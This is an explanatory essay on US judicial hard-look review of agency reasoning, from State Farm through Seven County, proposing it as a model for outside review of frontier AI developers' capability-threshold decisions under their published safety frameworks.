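# Hard-Look Review and Reasoned Decision-Making as a Model for Reviewing AI Developers' Risk Decisions

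## What is judicial review of agency reasoning, and which AI decisions might it fit?

In judicial review of agency reasoning, a United States court examines the reasons a government agency gave for a challenged decision, and cancels the decision or sends it back if those reasons are inadequate. The court asks whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained how that evidence led to its choice, a duty lawyers call reasoned decision-making. It can uphold a decision it disagrees with. The more searching form of this review is called hard-look review. Courts have long reviewed decisions on subjects such as nuclear waste and car safety, where judges know far less than the agency's officials.

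Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make decisions similar to those agencies make. They must judge, on incomplete scientific evidence, whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe and whether their precautions are good enough to release it anyway. Few outsiders have the data or staff to repeat that work, so a method for judging experts by the reasons they give may be useful, although courts developed it for public bodies acting under public law.

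### Agencies and the Administrative Procedure Act

Congress creates federal agencies by statute and gives each some part of the law to carry out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for instance, limits air pollution, and the Social Security Administration decides claims for disability benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), agencies act mainly by issuing rules that bind the public, deciding individual cases such as license applications, and bringing enforcement actions against people who break the law.

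The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 followed the expansion of federal agencies during the New Deal and was the first government-wide attempt to standardize their work. It sets default procedures for making rules and deciding cases. It also lets people harmed by an agency sue in federal court, under certain conditions. The plaintiff must show a concrete injury that a favorable ruling would probably remedy. The agency must have finished deliberating, and its action must have legal consequences. Courts also decline to review a decision if Congress left it so completely to the agency that there is "no law to apply," because a judge then has no standard for evaluating it.

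Section 706, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Scope of review* (2011), sets out the court's powers. A court can order an agency to take action that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, and it must set aside agency action on any of six grounds. Several of these grounds concern legality in a narrow sense, such as a breach of the Constitution, action beyond the agency's statutory authority or a failure to follow required procedure. Section 706(2)(A) goes further into the decision itself, covering action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion." Courts have developed arbitrary-and-capricious review from those words, and they apply it to most policy decisions and to facts that agencies find in informal proceedings, such as rulemaking with public comment.

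A court that finds a violation usually remands the decision (sends it back for the agency to make or explain again) and may also vacate it (cancel it in the meantime). The court does not make the decision for the agency. For example, if an agency misses a statutory deadline for issuing regulations, a court can compel it to issue them but cannot dictate their content (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Plaintiffs cannot win money damages under the APA.

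### Checking reasons and deciding afresh

Courts now decide questions of law *de novo*, as though nobody had answered them before. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

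Courts defer to agencies' judgments of fact and policy, meaning that they may leave a judgment standing even if they would have judged differently. In *State Farm* (1983), a case about a car-safety rule, the Supreme Court described arbitrary-and-capricious review as "narrow" and said that a court "is not to substitute its judgment for that of the agency." The agency must still examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Court named four ways an agency can fail, including ignoring an important aspect of the problem. A judge may therefore uphold a choice that seems second-best, or strike down one that looks sensible because the agency's reasons do not support it.

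Two cases from the Congressional Research Service guide illustrate this. In *Judulang v. Holder*, the Supreme Court reviewed a Board of Immigration Appeals policy on which resident aliens could apply for relief from removal. The policy depended on comparing provisions of the immigration statute, and the Court found that this comparison had no connection to the merits of removing anyone or to the running of the immigration system. The Court could hold the policy arbitrary without deciding who deserved relief. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court put a Clean Air Act rule on hold because the EPA had probably failed to respond adequately to a public comment. The justices did not need to estimate for themselves how far the states should cut pollution.

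### What a frontier developer decides

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

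Most of these documents center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, covers a model that gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility, while xAI and Magic rely much more on scores in standard tests.

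The company starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from something the AI can do to a catastrophe, and sets a threshold on that path. It then tests the model, which may involve written questions, trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model's help, and attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous advice. Staff weigh the results, and the company judges whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company also judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, including filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. Both judgments are threshold decisions.

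Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft the risk assessment and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with deployment. The board must also approve if the case for deployment depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk.

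Outsiders learn about these decisions mainly from system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests and safety findings. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether and why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. The August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as eight numbered claims followed by a list of limitations. This argument is already fairly close to the statement of reasons that an agency publishes with a rule.

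### Why the tests rarely settle the matter

Suppose a company sets a threshold at "significant help" to someone with an undergraduate science degree in making a known biological weapon. It recruits forty such people and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the real work. Twenty may use the model, and the other twenty have only the internet. Nine people finish the task with the model and five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide in the model's favor about one time in six. The model also beats most experts on a written exam, but a virologist who reads its advice finds two mistakes that would ruin the result.

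A larger trial would reduce the role of luck but leave the other doubts in place. Someone would still have to decide whether four extra successes in twenty are "significant," how closely the harmless task resembles the real one, and whether an attacker with money and six months to spare would catch the two mistakes. Competent teams could disagree about the same results, but each could write down how it weighed the exam against the trial and what it made of the virologist's finding. An outsider could then check that account for gaps without entering a laboratory.

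Numerical thresholds run into the same difficulty. One branch of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether AI progress has reached double its earlier rate and whether automation plausibly explains much of the change. In the policy's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate contains two such years of progress, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But one of the baselines is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and it concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

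The company's findings on particular models contain similar admissions. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty." A company has little to gain from exaggerating its own doubts, so these statements are good evidence that test results leave much of the decision to judgment, though they don't establish that the judgments were right.

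The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, wrote that Anthropic's assessments are in the end "a function of vibes," but granted that most of the resulting decisions are good. Mowshowitz accepted the company's November finding on biology but complained that nobody could tell what higher test result would have changed it. On AI research, Mowshowitz rejected the company's finding and cited a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. A reviewer could ask whether Anthropic had explained why a speed-up of that size would fall below the threshold, without having to measure the speed-up independently.

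### Borrowing the method

Of the many choices an AI company makes, threshold decisions are the most promising candidates for an outsider to judge by their reasons, without redoing the science. A published framework supplies a standard, experts apply it to uncertain evidence, and the system card or Risk Report gives at least some of the reasons. A company's choice of prices has no comparable standard behind it, so a reviewer would be like a court with no law to apply. Even for threshold decisions the standard is unusual, because a developer writes its own framework and can change it, whereas Congress writes the statute that binds an agency. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, for example, it gave up an earlier commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did.

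The APA does not bind private companies. Its chapter on judicial review covers agencies, which *Application; definitions* (2011), a section of the U.S. Code, defines as an "authority of the Government of the United States." Nobody can sue Anthropic or OpenAI under section 706 for reasoning badly about an AI model. Anyone who wants this kind of review for AI developers would have to give it force by some other means, such as a new statute, a contract or a company's own promise. They would also need an argument for why a private firm owes outsiders adequate reasons.

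A larger debate concerns agencies that use AI to make their own decisions. The Harvard Law Review Note *Machine Rulemaking* (2025) considers whether rules based on machine learning can pass arbitrary-and-capricious review, and Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose factors for courts to weigh in such cases. In a threshold decision, by contrast, the people running a private company judge an AI model.

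Some developers have begun to invite scrutiny of their reasoning. Under its policy, Anthropic will ask outside reviewers whether a Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks and how strong its analysis is. Courts ask agencies similar questions. The reviewers will also state whether they disagree with the report's key claims, which is closer to deciding the matter afresh. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment. The policy requires such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's governance, requests one, or if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and its public version omits information that a reader would need to assess the company's conclusions.

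## What does a court ask under the State Farm test?

Most of the questions courts now ask about an agency's reasoning come from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court case about car safety. An agency had repealed a rule that it had once expected to save thousands of lives a year. The Court let the agency's view of the facts stand but ruled against the agency because its explanation did not support the repeal.

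### The rule and its repeal

In 1966 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to issue practicable safety standards for cars, and the Secretary delegated the work to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Standard 208, issued in 1967, required seatbelts in all cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. The two types were the airbag and an automatic seatbelt that stays attached to the door and moves into place by itself.

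Over about 60 rulemaking notices, officials imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed a passive-restraint requirement. The 1977 version covered large cars from model year 1982 and all new cars by model year 1984, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In July 1980, when thousands of equipped cars were on the road, it still expected them to save 9,000 more lives a year.

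A new Secretary reopened the matter in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic troubles, and NHTSA rescinded the requirement later that year. Its view of the technology was the same, but manufacturers' plans had changed. In 1977 NHTSA had assumed that they would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. Once detached, the belts would protect people only if they chose to fasten them, as with ordinary belts. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict any significant rise in belt use, and it would not impose a cost of about $1 billion for such a doubtful benefit. It also feared that an expensive, ineffective rule would turn the public against safety regulation. The insurance company State Farm and an association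 of insurers sued.

### Why the justices agreed on airbags and split on belts

NHTSA's objection applied only to detachable belts. The agency still considered airbags effective, yet "not one sentence" of its rulemaking statement discussed requiring airbags alone. All nine justices held the repeal arbitrary for that reason. Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that the failure of one permitted device would justify, at most, amending the rule to disallow that device. Lawyers defending the repeal cited problems with airbags in small cars and possible public hostility, but the Court disregarded these reasons because NHTSA had not given them when it acted.

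White wrote that an agency does not have to discuss every imaginable alternative. But NHTSA had to discuss requiring airbags because the existing standard already allowed them and the agency itself had judged them effective and worth their cost.

NHTSA's surveys found that 34 percent of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with manual belts used them, against 84 percent in Rabbits with automatic belts. The figures were 34 and 72 percent in 1978 and 1979 Chevettes, and 31 and 70 percent in 1980 Chevettes. The appeals court had said that the rule would justify its cost if belt use rose by 13 percentage points, and even half the smallest gain in these surveys would be 19 points. But NHTSA replied that most of these cars had an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the belt was fastened, and that their buyers were not typical. Although General Motors had dropped the interlock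 from the 1980 Chevettes, the Supreme Court accepted that answer because it considered how far a field study generalizes to be a question for the agency's expertise.

Five justices nevertheless found the explanation inadequate because NHTSA had overlooked inertia. A person must fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and NHTSA's own studies suggested that many others simply forgot or found belts a bother. The majority held that NHTSA had to consider why detachable belts might raise use, without deciding that they would. White wrote that an agency may repeal a rule because of serious uncertainty, but it cannot just cite "substantial uncertainty" as its reason. It must explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking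 for more.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for himself and three other justices, thought NHTSA had adequately explained its decision, though he called the explanation "by no means a model." The agency had predicted a small increase in belt use and judged that the gain was not worth the cost. Rehnquist also observed that the change seemed related to the election of a president from another party, which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing costs and benefits within the limits Congress had set. White's opinion does not discuss the election. Rehnquist agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it gave up on both airbags and a type of automatic belt that drivers could not detach. The justices disagreed only about how specific an explanation must be once an agency has addressed a subject.

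The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which was free to reconsider, keep or amend the standard. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Geier v. American Honda* describes nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation before the Secretary issued a new version in 1984. According to another Department brief, the new version required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986.

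### Four ways to fail

White's opinion lists four defects that would normally make an agency's rule arbitrary. One is reliance on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. Courts identify those factors by reading the statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Conservation groups challenged federal funding for a six-lane highway through a Memphis park. The law allowed such a route only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, and the government argued that "prudent" let the Secretary of Transportation weigh the park against cost, safety and other interests as he saw fit. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a route through a park is nearly always cheaper and less disruptive because the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. If those advantages counted equally with the park, Congress would have had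 no need to pass the law. They could outweigh the park only in unusual cases, such as when the cost of other routes reached "extraordinary magnitudes."

The carmakers' preferences raised a similar problem in *State Farm*. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag, and that Congress had passed the safety law because manufacturers were not responsive enough to safety concerns. NHTSA therefore could not drop the standard simply because manufacturers had chosen an ineffective seatbelt. Without a statute, a court has little basis for applying this ground, so it may be the hardest of the four to apply to a private AI developer.

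The next defect is that the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem." The standard example is NHTSA's silence about airbags. The word "entirely" makes this requirement fairly easy to meet. If NHTSA had rejected an airbags-only rule in a few reasoned paragraphs, the lawsuit would have been about whether those reasons were good enough. Rehnquist wrote that the agency could still rescind the whole standard if it found a rational explanation.

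An agency also fails the test if its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it. NHTSA had grouped the automatic belt that drivers could not detach with the ignition interlock, which was so unpopular that in 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring it. NHTSA said that people feared being trapped after a crash and that the public might rebel again. But this belt had a spool that let out slack so that the occupant could climb out, and in 1978 NHTSA had approved one such design, saying it expected no serious problems with escape. Unlike the interlock, the belt also did not stop anyone from starting the car. On public reaction, the appeals court had found that "every indication in the record points the other way." NHTSA could change its view of this belt, but it had to explain why.

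Last, the court asks whether the agency's explanation is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it. *State Farm* has no clear example. The closest is NHTSA's inference from the failure of detachable belts that cars needed no passive restraint at all, which the Court treated mainly as a failure to consider airbags.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a commonsense prediction that had no data behind it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, predicted that broadcasters would air more isolated swear words if its indecency rules exempted them. The Court called this prediction "an exercise in logic rather than clairvoyance." It also refused to demand proof that such words harm children, since nobody could run a study that deliberately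 exposed some children to them and shielded others from all indecency. The Court distinguished this from cases where an agency failed to gather evidence it could readily obtain, such as *State Farm*.

### From the facts to the choice

All four grounds rest on the requirement of a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." That phrase comes from *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1962), a U.S. Supreme Court opinion that White had written two decades earlier.

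Small trucking companies in Nebraska had resisted the Teamsters union's efforts to organize their workers. The companies depended on larger, unionized carriers to take their freight beyond the state. In 1956 the union used a clause in its contracts with the larger carriers to start a boycott, and many of those carriers stopped exchanging freight with the small companies. The small companies then formed a carrier of their own and applied to the Interstate Commerce Commission for permission to run long-distance routes. The Commission found that the boycott had caused serious gaps in service and granted part of the application.

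The Court accepted those findings. But the Commission could have ordered the larger carriers to stop refusing freight, and almost everything it had found favored that remedy. Service had been adequate before the boycott, union pressure was the only cause of the trouble, and the existing carriers had spare capacity. Some had kept exchanging freight with the small companies, and the Commission thought the others' fears of union reprisals were greatly exaggerated. A new permanent competitor would also take business from carriers that had behaved properly. The Commission dismissed the alternative, saying that its availability "does not alter the situation."

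That sentence gave the Court nothing to review. The facts established a need to do something, but the Commission did not explain why it chose the more drastic remedy. White quoted an earlier dissent's warning that without strict requirements expertise could become "a monster which rules with no practical limits on its discretion." The Court set the order aside but did not prescribe the other remedy, and it left open the possibility that different facts could justify a new carrier.

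NHTSA's repeal had the same gap. The agency had found that drivers would detach one kind of belt, but it chose to require no passive restraints at all. A reviewer can notice a missing step like this without knowing much about trucking or crashes, by listing the findings and checking whether they favor the choice over the obvious alternatives.

### Where the "hard look" came from

White did not use the phrase "hard look" in *State Farm*, but it later became associated with the case. Its best-known source is Judge Harold Leventhal's opinion in *Greater Boston Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1970), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In a footnote, Leventhal credited two 1969 decisions of the same court, *WAIT Radio* and *Pikes Peak Broadcasting*.

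The case ended a sixteen-year contest for a television channel in Boston. The FCC had taken the channel from WHDH, a company owned by a local newspaper's publisher, and given it to a rival. Leventhal saw reasons for the court to be vigilant. WHDH's Robert Choate had twice taken the FCC's chairman to lunch while an earlier application was pending, which the FCC regarded as an attempt at improper influence. The FCC had also rejected its own hearing examiner's recommendation, and its policy on license renewals was changing. Leventhal wrote that a court should intervene if it becomes aware, "especially from a combination of danger signals," that an agency has not taken a hard look at the main problems. If the agency has taken a hard look, the court should affirm even if it would have made different findings itself.

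In this account the agency takes the hard look, and the court checks that it did. Leventhal examined the FCC's procedures and reasons at length and still upheld its decision. The opinion gives several justifications for this approach. Having to state reasons makes officials focus on the values their decision serves, which reduces the influence of "unconscious preference and irrelevant prejudice." It also gives the public grounds for confidence in the process.

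The Supreme Court made a similar demand the following year in *Overton Park*. The Secretary had approved the Memphis highway without stating any factual findings, and the lower courts had relied on sworn statements that officials prepared for the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a court should presume an official acted properly, but that this presumption did not shield him from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review." It called for a substantial inquiry in three parts:

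- whether the Secretary understood the limits of his authority and could reasonably have believed that his decision fell within them;
- whether he considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error of judgment;
- whether he followed the required procedures.

The Court added that the inquiry into the facts had to be "searching and careful," though the ultimate standard was narrow. A court can satisfy both requirements by thoroughly examining what the official knew and considered, then accepting any conclusion that a reasonable official could have reached on that basis. The Court did not require the Secretary to write formal findings after the fact, but sent the case back so that a trial judge could review the material the Secretary had before him when he decided. In *Bowman Transportation* (1974), the Court combined the "relevant factors" test with the "rational connection" from *Burlington*,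 and *State Farm* repeated both.

### When an agency changes its mind

*State Farm* required an agency changing course to supply a reasoned analysis, a phrase White took from *Greater Boston*. Courts disagreed about whether this requirement made a change harder to defend than a new policy, and the question reached the Supreme Court in *Fox*. For years the FCC had treated a single non-literal swear word as too brief to be indecent. In 2004, after Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, it announced that one use could be enough. It then found two earlier Fox broadcasts indecent but imposed no penalty. The appeals court held that the FCC had to show why its old reasons were no longer decisive and why the new rule served the statute at least as well.

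The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position, and cannot silently depart from a policy or ignore rules still on the books. The new policy must be lawful and supported by good reasons, and the agency must believe it is better, which a deliberate change normally indicates. The agency does not have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. Scalia read *State Farm* as requiring more explanation for a policy change than for a decision not to act, which requires less explanation than a new rule.

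An agency must give a more detailed justification when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy in arranging their affairs. The repeal in *State Farm* would probably have needed this more detailed justification, since NHTSA had found large safety benefits in 1977 and doubted any significant benefit in 1981.

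Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote for the result but wrote separately. On the law firm Faegre Drinker's (2009) reading of the opinions, Kennedy and the four dissenters formed a majority for requiring an agency that reverses an earlier determination to explain why it now rejects the considerations behind it. This requirement probably differs little from Scalia's test where the agency gave detailed reasons the first time, because a good explanation of the new policy would have to address those reasons.

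Anthropic's two revisions of its AI research threshold in 2026 show how the *Fox* test might apply to a developer. Reviewers would check whether the company openly acknowledged each change and gave good reasons for it, without asking whether the new threshold was better than the last. They would expect a fuller explanation if the company had abandoned an earlier factual finding.

### When an agency must answer objections

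An agency that makes rules through public notice and comment must explain its response to material comments, according to *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA's "Good Neighbor" Emissions-Regulation Plan*, the law firm Gibson Dunn's account of *Ohio v. EPA* (2024).

That case concerned a plan to reduce the ozone pollution that 23 states sent to their neighbors. As ELR's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) summarizes it, the EPA chose the most cost-effective controls for improving air downwind, assuming that all 23 states would take part. If any state dropped out, the same controls would still apply to the rest. The objection was that the EPA had not considered how the plan would work with fewer states. Further spending may stop paying off at a different point for a smaller group with different industries and different neighbors.

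The Supreme Court suspended the plan by five votes to four while the litigation continued. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that perhaps the number of states made no difference to which controls were best, but "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2024). Unlike a complaint about an incidental detail, the comment put the whole plan in doubt because it challenged an assumption on which the EPA's choice of controls depended.

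Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in dissent that the Court had blocked the plan over an alleged procedural error that "likely had no impact" on it (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court blocks EPA's 'Good Neighbor' air pollution rule*). Leventhal had similarly said in *Greater Boston* that courts should not upset a decision over immaterial errors. But judges who ask whether a proper answer would have changed the plan must guess at an analysis the agency never published.

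## How closely do courts check scientific predictions made under uncertainty?

When a developer finds that a model falls short of a biological-weapons threshold, it is predicting what attackers could do with the model, often based on a few small trials and expert opinion. Agencies make similar predictions about buried waste, polluted air and new products, and judges usually give these predictions their most lenient review. The leading case was decided two and a half weeks before *State Farm*.

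### The waste that would never escape

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accounted for radioactive waste when licensing reactors. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major actions, including licensing. In 1974 the NRC adopted Table S-3 so that each licensing board would not have to study the whole life of uranium fuel again. The table lists the resources that the fuel cycle uses and the pollutants it releases to support a typical reactor for a year. Boards put these figures into each plant's cost-benefit analysis.

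The table's line for the most dangerous waste showed 11 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) per plant per year, but assumed that a permanent underground repository would contain all of it (McChesney, 1983, *Vermont Yankee Revisited*). This "zero-release" assumption meant that the risk of a leak could not count against any plant's license. Nobody had yet built such a repository, and the NRC acknowledged a remote possibility that water could enter one and dissolve its contents.

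The D.C. Circuit struck down this part of the rule in 1982. Judge David Bazelon cited studies, which the NRC itself accepted, that showed substantial doubt about whether anyone could develop a repository and whether it would work as planned. He wrote that putting the cost at zero despite those doubts was "a self-evident error in judgment." He also objected that the table kept the doubts from affecting any licensing decision.

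The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the NRC used the assumption only to license individual plants, not to choose a method of disposal, and that other proceedings would examine long-term storage more fully. The assumption was also a single figure in a table that deliberately overstated environmental effects. The NRC had summarized the main uncertainties for the public, called the probability of intrusion into the repository small, and judged the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable." It had therefore concluded that the uncertainties were too small to change the outcome for any one plant.

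O'Connor also wrote that the NRC was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science," and that a court reviewing that kind of determination, "as opposed to simple findings of fact," must generally be "at its most deferential" (quoted in the Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court*).

McChesney found the result troubling because it seemed to let the NRC treat doubts about whether waste would stay in place for 250,000 years only briefly. But McChesney thought the Court had little choice, because NEPA set no standard for how much weight an uncertainty deserves. A court that demanded more weight would have been making the NRC's decision for it. McChesney suggested that a rewritten statute might require agencies to consider uncertainties in proportion to the size of the risk.

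Much of O'Connor's reasoning would not help an AI developer. The NRC could reasonably make an optimistic assumption about the repository because it would examine the repository again before licensing it. A threshold decision is often the last check before a model's release, and it is the main point at which the company considers the danger in question. An optimistic assumption in that decision is also not offset by pessimistic ones elsewhere, unless the company can show that it built caution into the rest of its analysis.

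### Bazelon and Leventhal on reading the science

Bazelon had taken part in an earlier dispute about how much science a judge should read. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), refiners and makers of lead additives challenged an EPA rule limiting lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." The EPA found that lead from car exhaust presented "a significant risk of harm," especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon.

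Hard proof was impossible to get. People also took in lead from food, and many children swallowed old paint. Once lead is in the blood its source makes no difference, so nobody could isolate the harm from exhaust. The EPA instead assembled partial evidence:

- In one neighborhood, women living 3.7 meters from a highway had about a third more lead in their blood than women living 38 meters or more away. In another, where the nearest women lived 33.5 meters from the road, researchers found no significant difference.
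- Prisoners who volunteered to live in a chamber with about twice the airborne lead of the most polluted cities saw their blood lead almost double in 18 weeks.
- A study that traced lead through the body attributed 28 percent of one man's blood lead to the air, and preliminary results from another subject agreed.

The manufacturers objected that no prisoner had reached the level at which doctors start to worry. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the court, replied that they were in effect complaining that the study "did not continue until the subjects were poisoned." Wright examined each study and asked whether the EPA had a sound reason for relying on it or discounting it. The full court upheld the rule five to four, after a three-judge panel had struck it down. In dissent, Judge Malcolm Wilkey saw gaps in the EPA's logic and noted that the White House science office had found the agency's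 position "unsupported by the evidence."

Bazelon agreed with the result but objected to judges weighing the studies at all. He considered such review by "technically illiterate judges" to be "dangerously unreliable," because judges with opposing views could each make simple, plausible claims about which data mattered more. He wanted courts to insist on a process that exposed the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, and leave them to find the errors.

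Judge Harold Leventhal, who six years earlier had described the hard look as the agency's duty, thought Bazelon was abandoning the judge's role. Leventhal summed up the proper attitude as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." In his view, judges did not have to settle scientific questions, but they had to know enough to tell whether the agency was being irrational, and judges in patent cases already learned the technical background they needed. He thought it better to have no judicial review at all than "a charade." He also argued that courts had allowed Congress to give agencies such broad powers because judges would check how the agencies used them.

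The D.C. Bar calls this "the debate of the decade." The Supreme Court largely settled it in 1978 in *Vermont Yankee*, an earlier round of the nuclear-waste litigation. It ruled that courts generally cannot impose procedures beyond those in the statutes, which ruled out Bazelon's approach. Judges must therefore read the evidence, as Leventhal said, but under *Baltimore Gas* they must be very reluctant to fault an agency's reading of it. Bazelon's 1982 opinion on the zero-release assumption did judge scientific evidence, and the Supreme Court reversed it for showing too little restraint.

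*Vermont Yankee* limits only what courts can demand of agencies. A statute or contract for reviewing AI developers could include Bazelon's procedures, such as requiring a company to show outside scientists its test plan and answer their criticisms before release. It could also require reviewers who understand biology or machine learning. This would address Bazelon's complaint about technically illiterate judges, but trained reviewers might be more tempted to replace the company's judgment with their own, as Leventhal thought the panel in *Ethyl* had done.

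### Is leniency the rule?

Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016) that *Baltimore Gas* describes what courts normally do and that *State Farm* is the exception. They counted 64 arbitrariness challenges that the Supreme Court had decided on the merits since the term in which it decided both cases. Bolinder's *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (2026) reports that agencies lost 13 percent of them, or 8 percent excluding the cases they also lost on statutory grounds. Most of the losing agencies had refused to act or had relied on something unrelated to the statute. Gersen and Vermeule consider this leniency sensible because agencies always decide with limited time and information, which makes ideal reasoning an unrealistic standard.

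Their count has limits as a measure of strictness. The justices choose which cases to hear, and a high success rate could also mean that agencies prepare their decisions carefully because they expect review. It also stops before several prominent defeats. In *Remedial Discretion and Judicial Supremacy*, Quinn Morris cites three of these as evidence of a "supercharged" hard look:

- *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), on adding a citizenship question to the census;
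- *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), on ending DACA, a program that protected some immigrants from deportation;
- *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), on the ozone plan for 23 states.

The Court did not reject a scientific prediction that the agency had explained in any of these cases. In the census case, as Bolinder notes, it held that the Secretary of Commerce was justified in overruling analysis by the department's own experts, and that his decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained." The government lost because the Court concluded that the Secretary's stated reason was a pretext. In *Regents*, the Department of Homeland Security had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending other benefits, or the interests of people who had relied on the program. In *Ohio*, the EPA had not answered a comment that challenged its central assumption. The Federalist Society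 essay, written before *Ohio*, reports Benjamin Eidelson's view that the census and DACA opinions were meant to make the administration explain itself openly and accept the political consequences of its choices.

In the recent cases that did depend on uncertain evidence, the Supreme Court sided with the agencies. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the FCC had loosened limits on how many media outlets one company could own in the same market. An appeals court faulted it for lacking good data on whether this would reduce ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC's change. The FCC had asked the public for evidence, received little, and predicted that the change was unlikely to harm such ownership, and the APA does not generally require agencies to commission their own studies. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a court simply ensures that the agency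 "has acted within a zone of reasonableness."

Kavanaugh also wrote the Court's opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about a proposed railroad in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had prepared an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit held that the statement did not adequately address the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It decided for itself what the statute meant by a "detailed" statement, then left the choice of details to the Board. The Court called for the highest level of deference to "predictive or scientific judgments" about a project's effects, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025).

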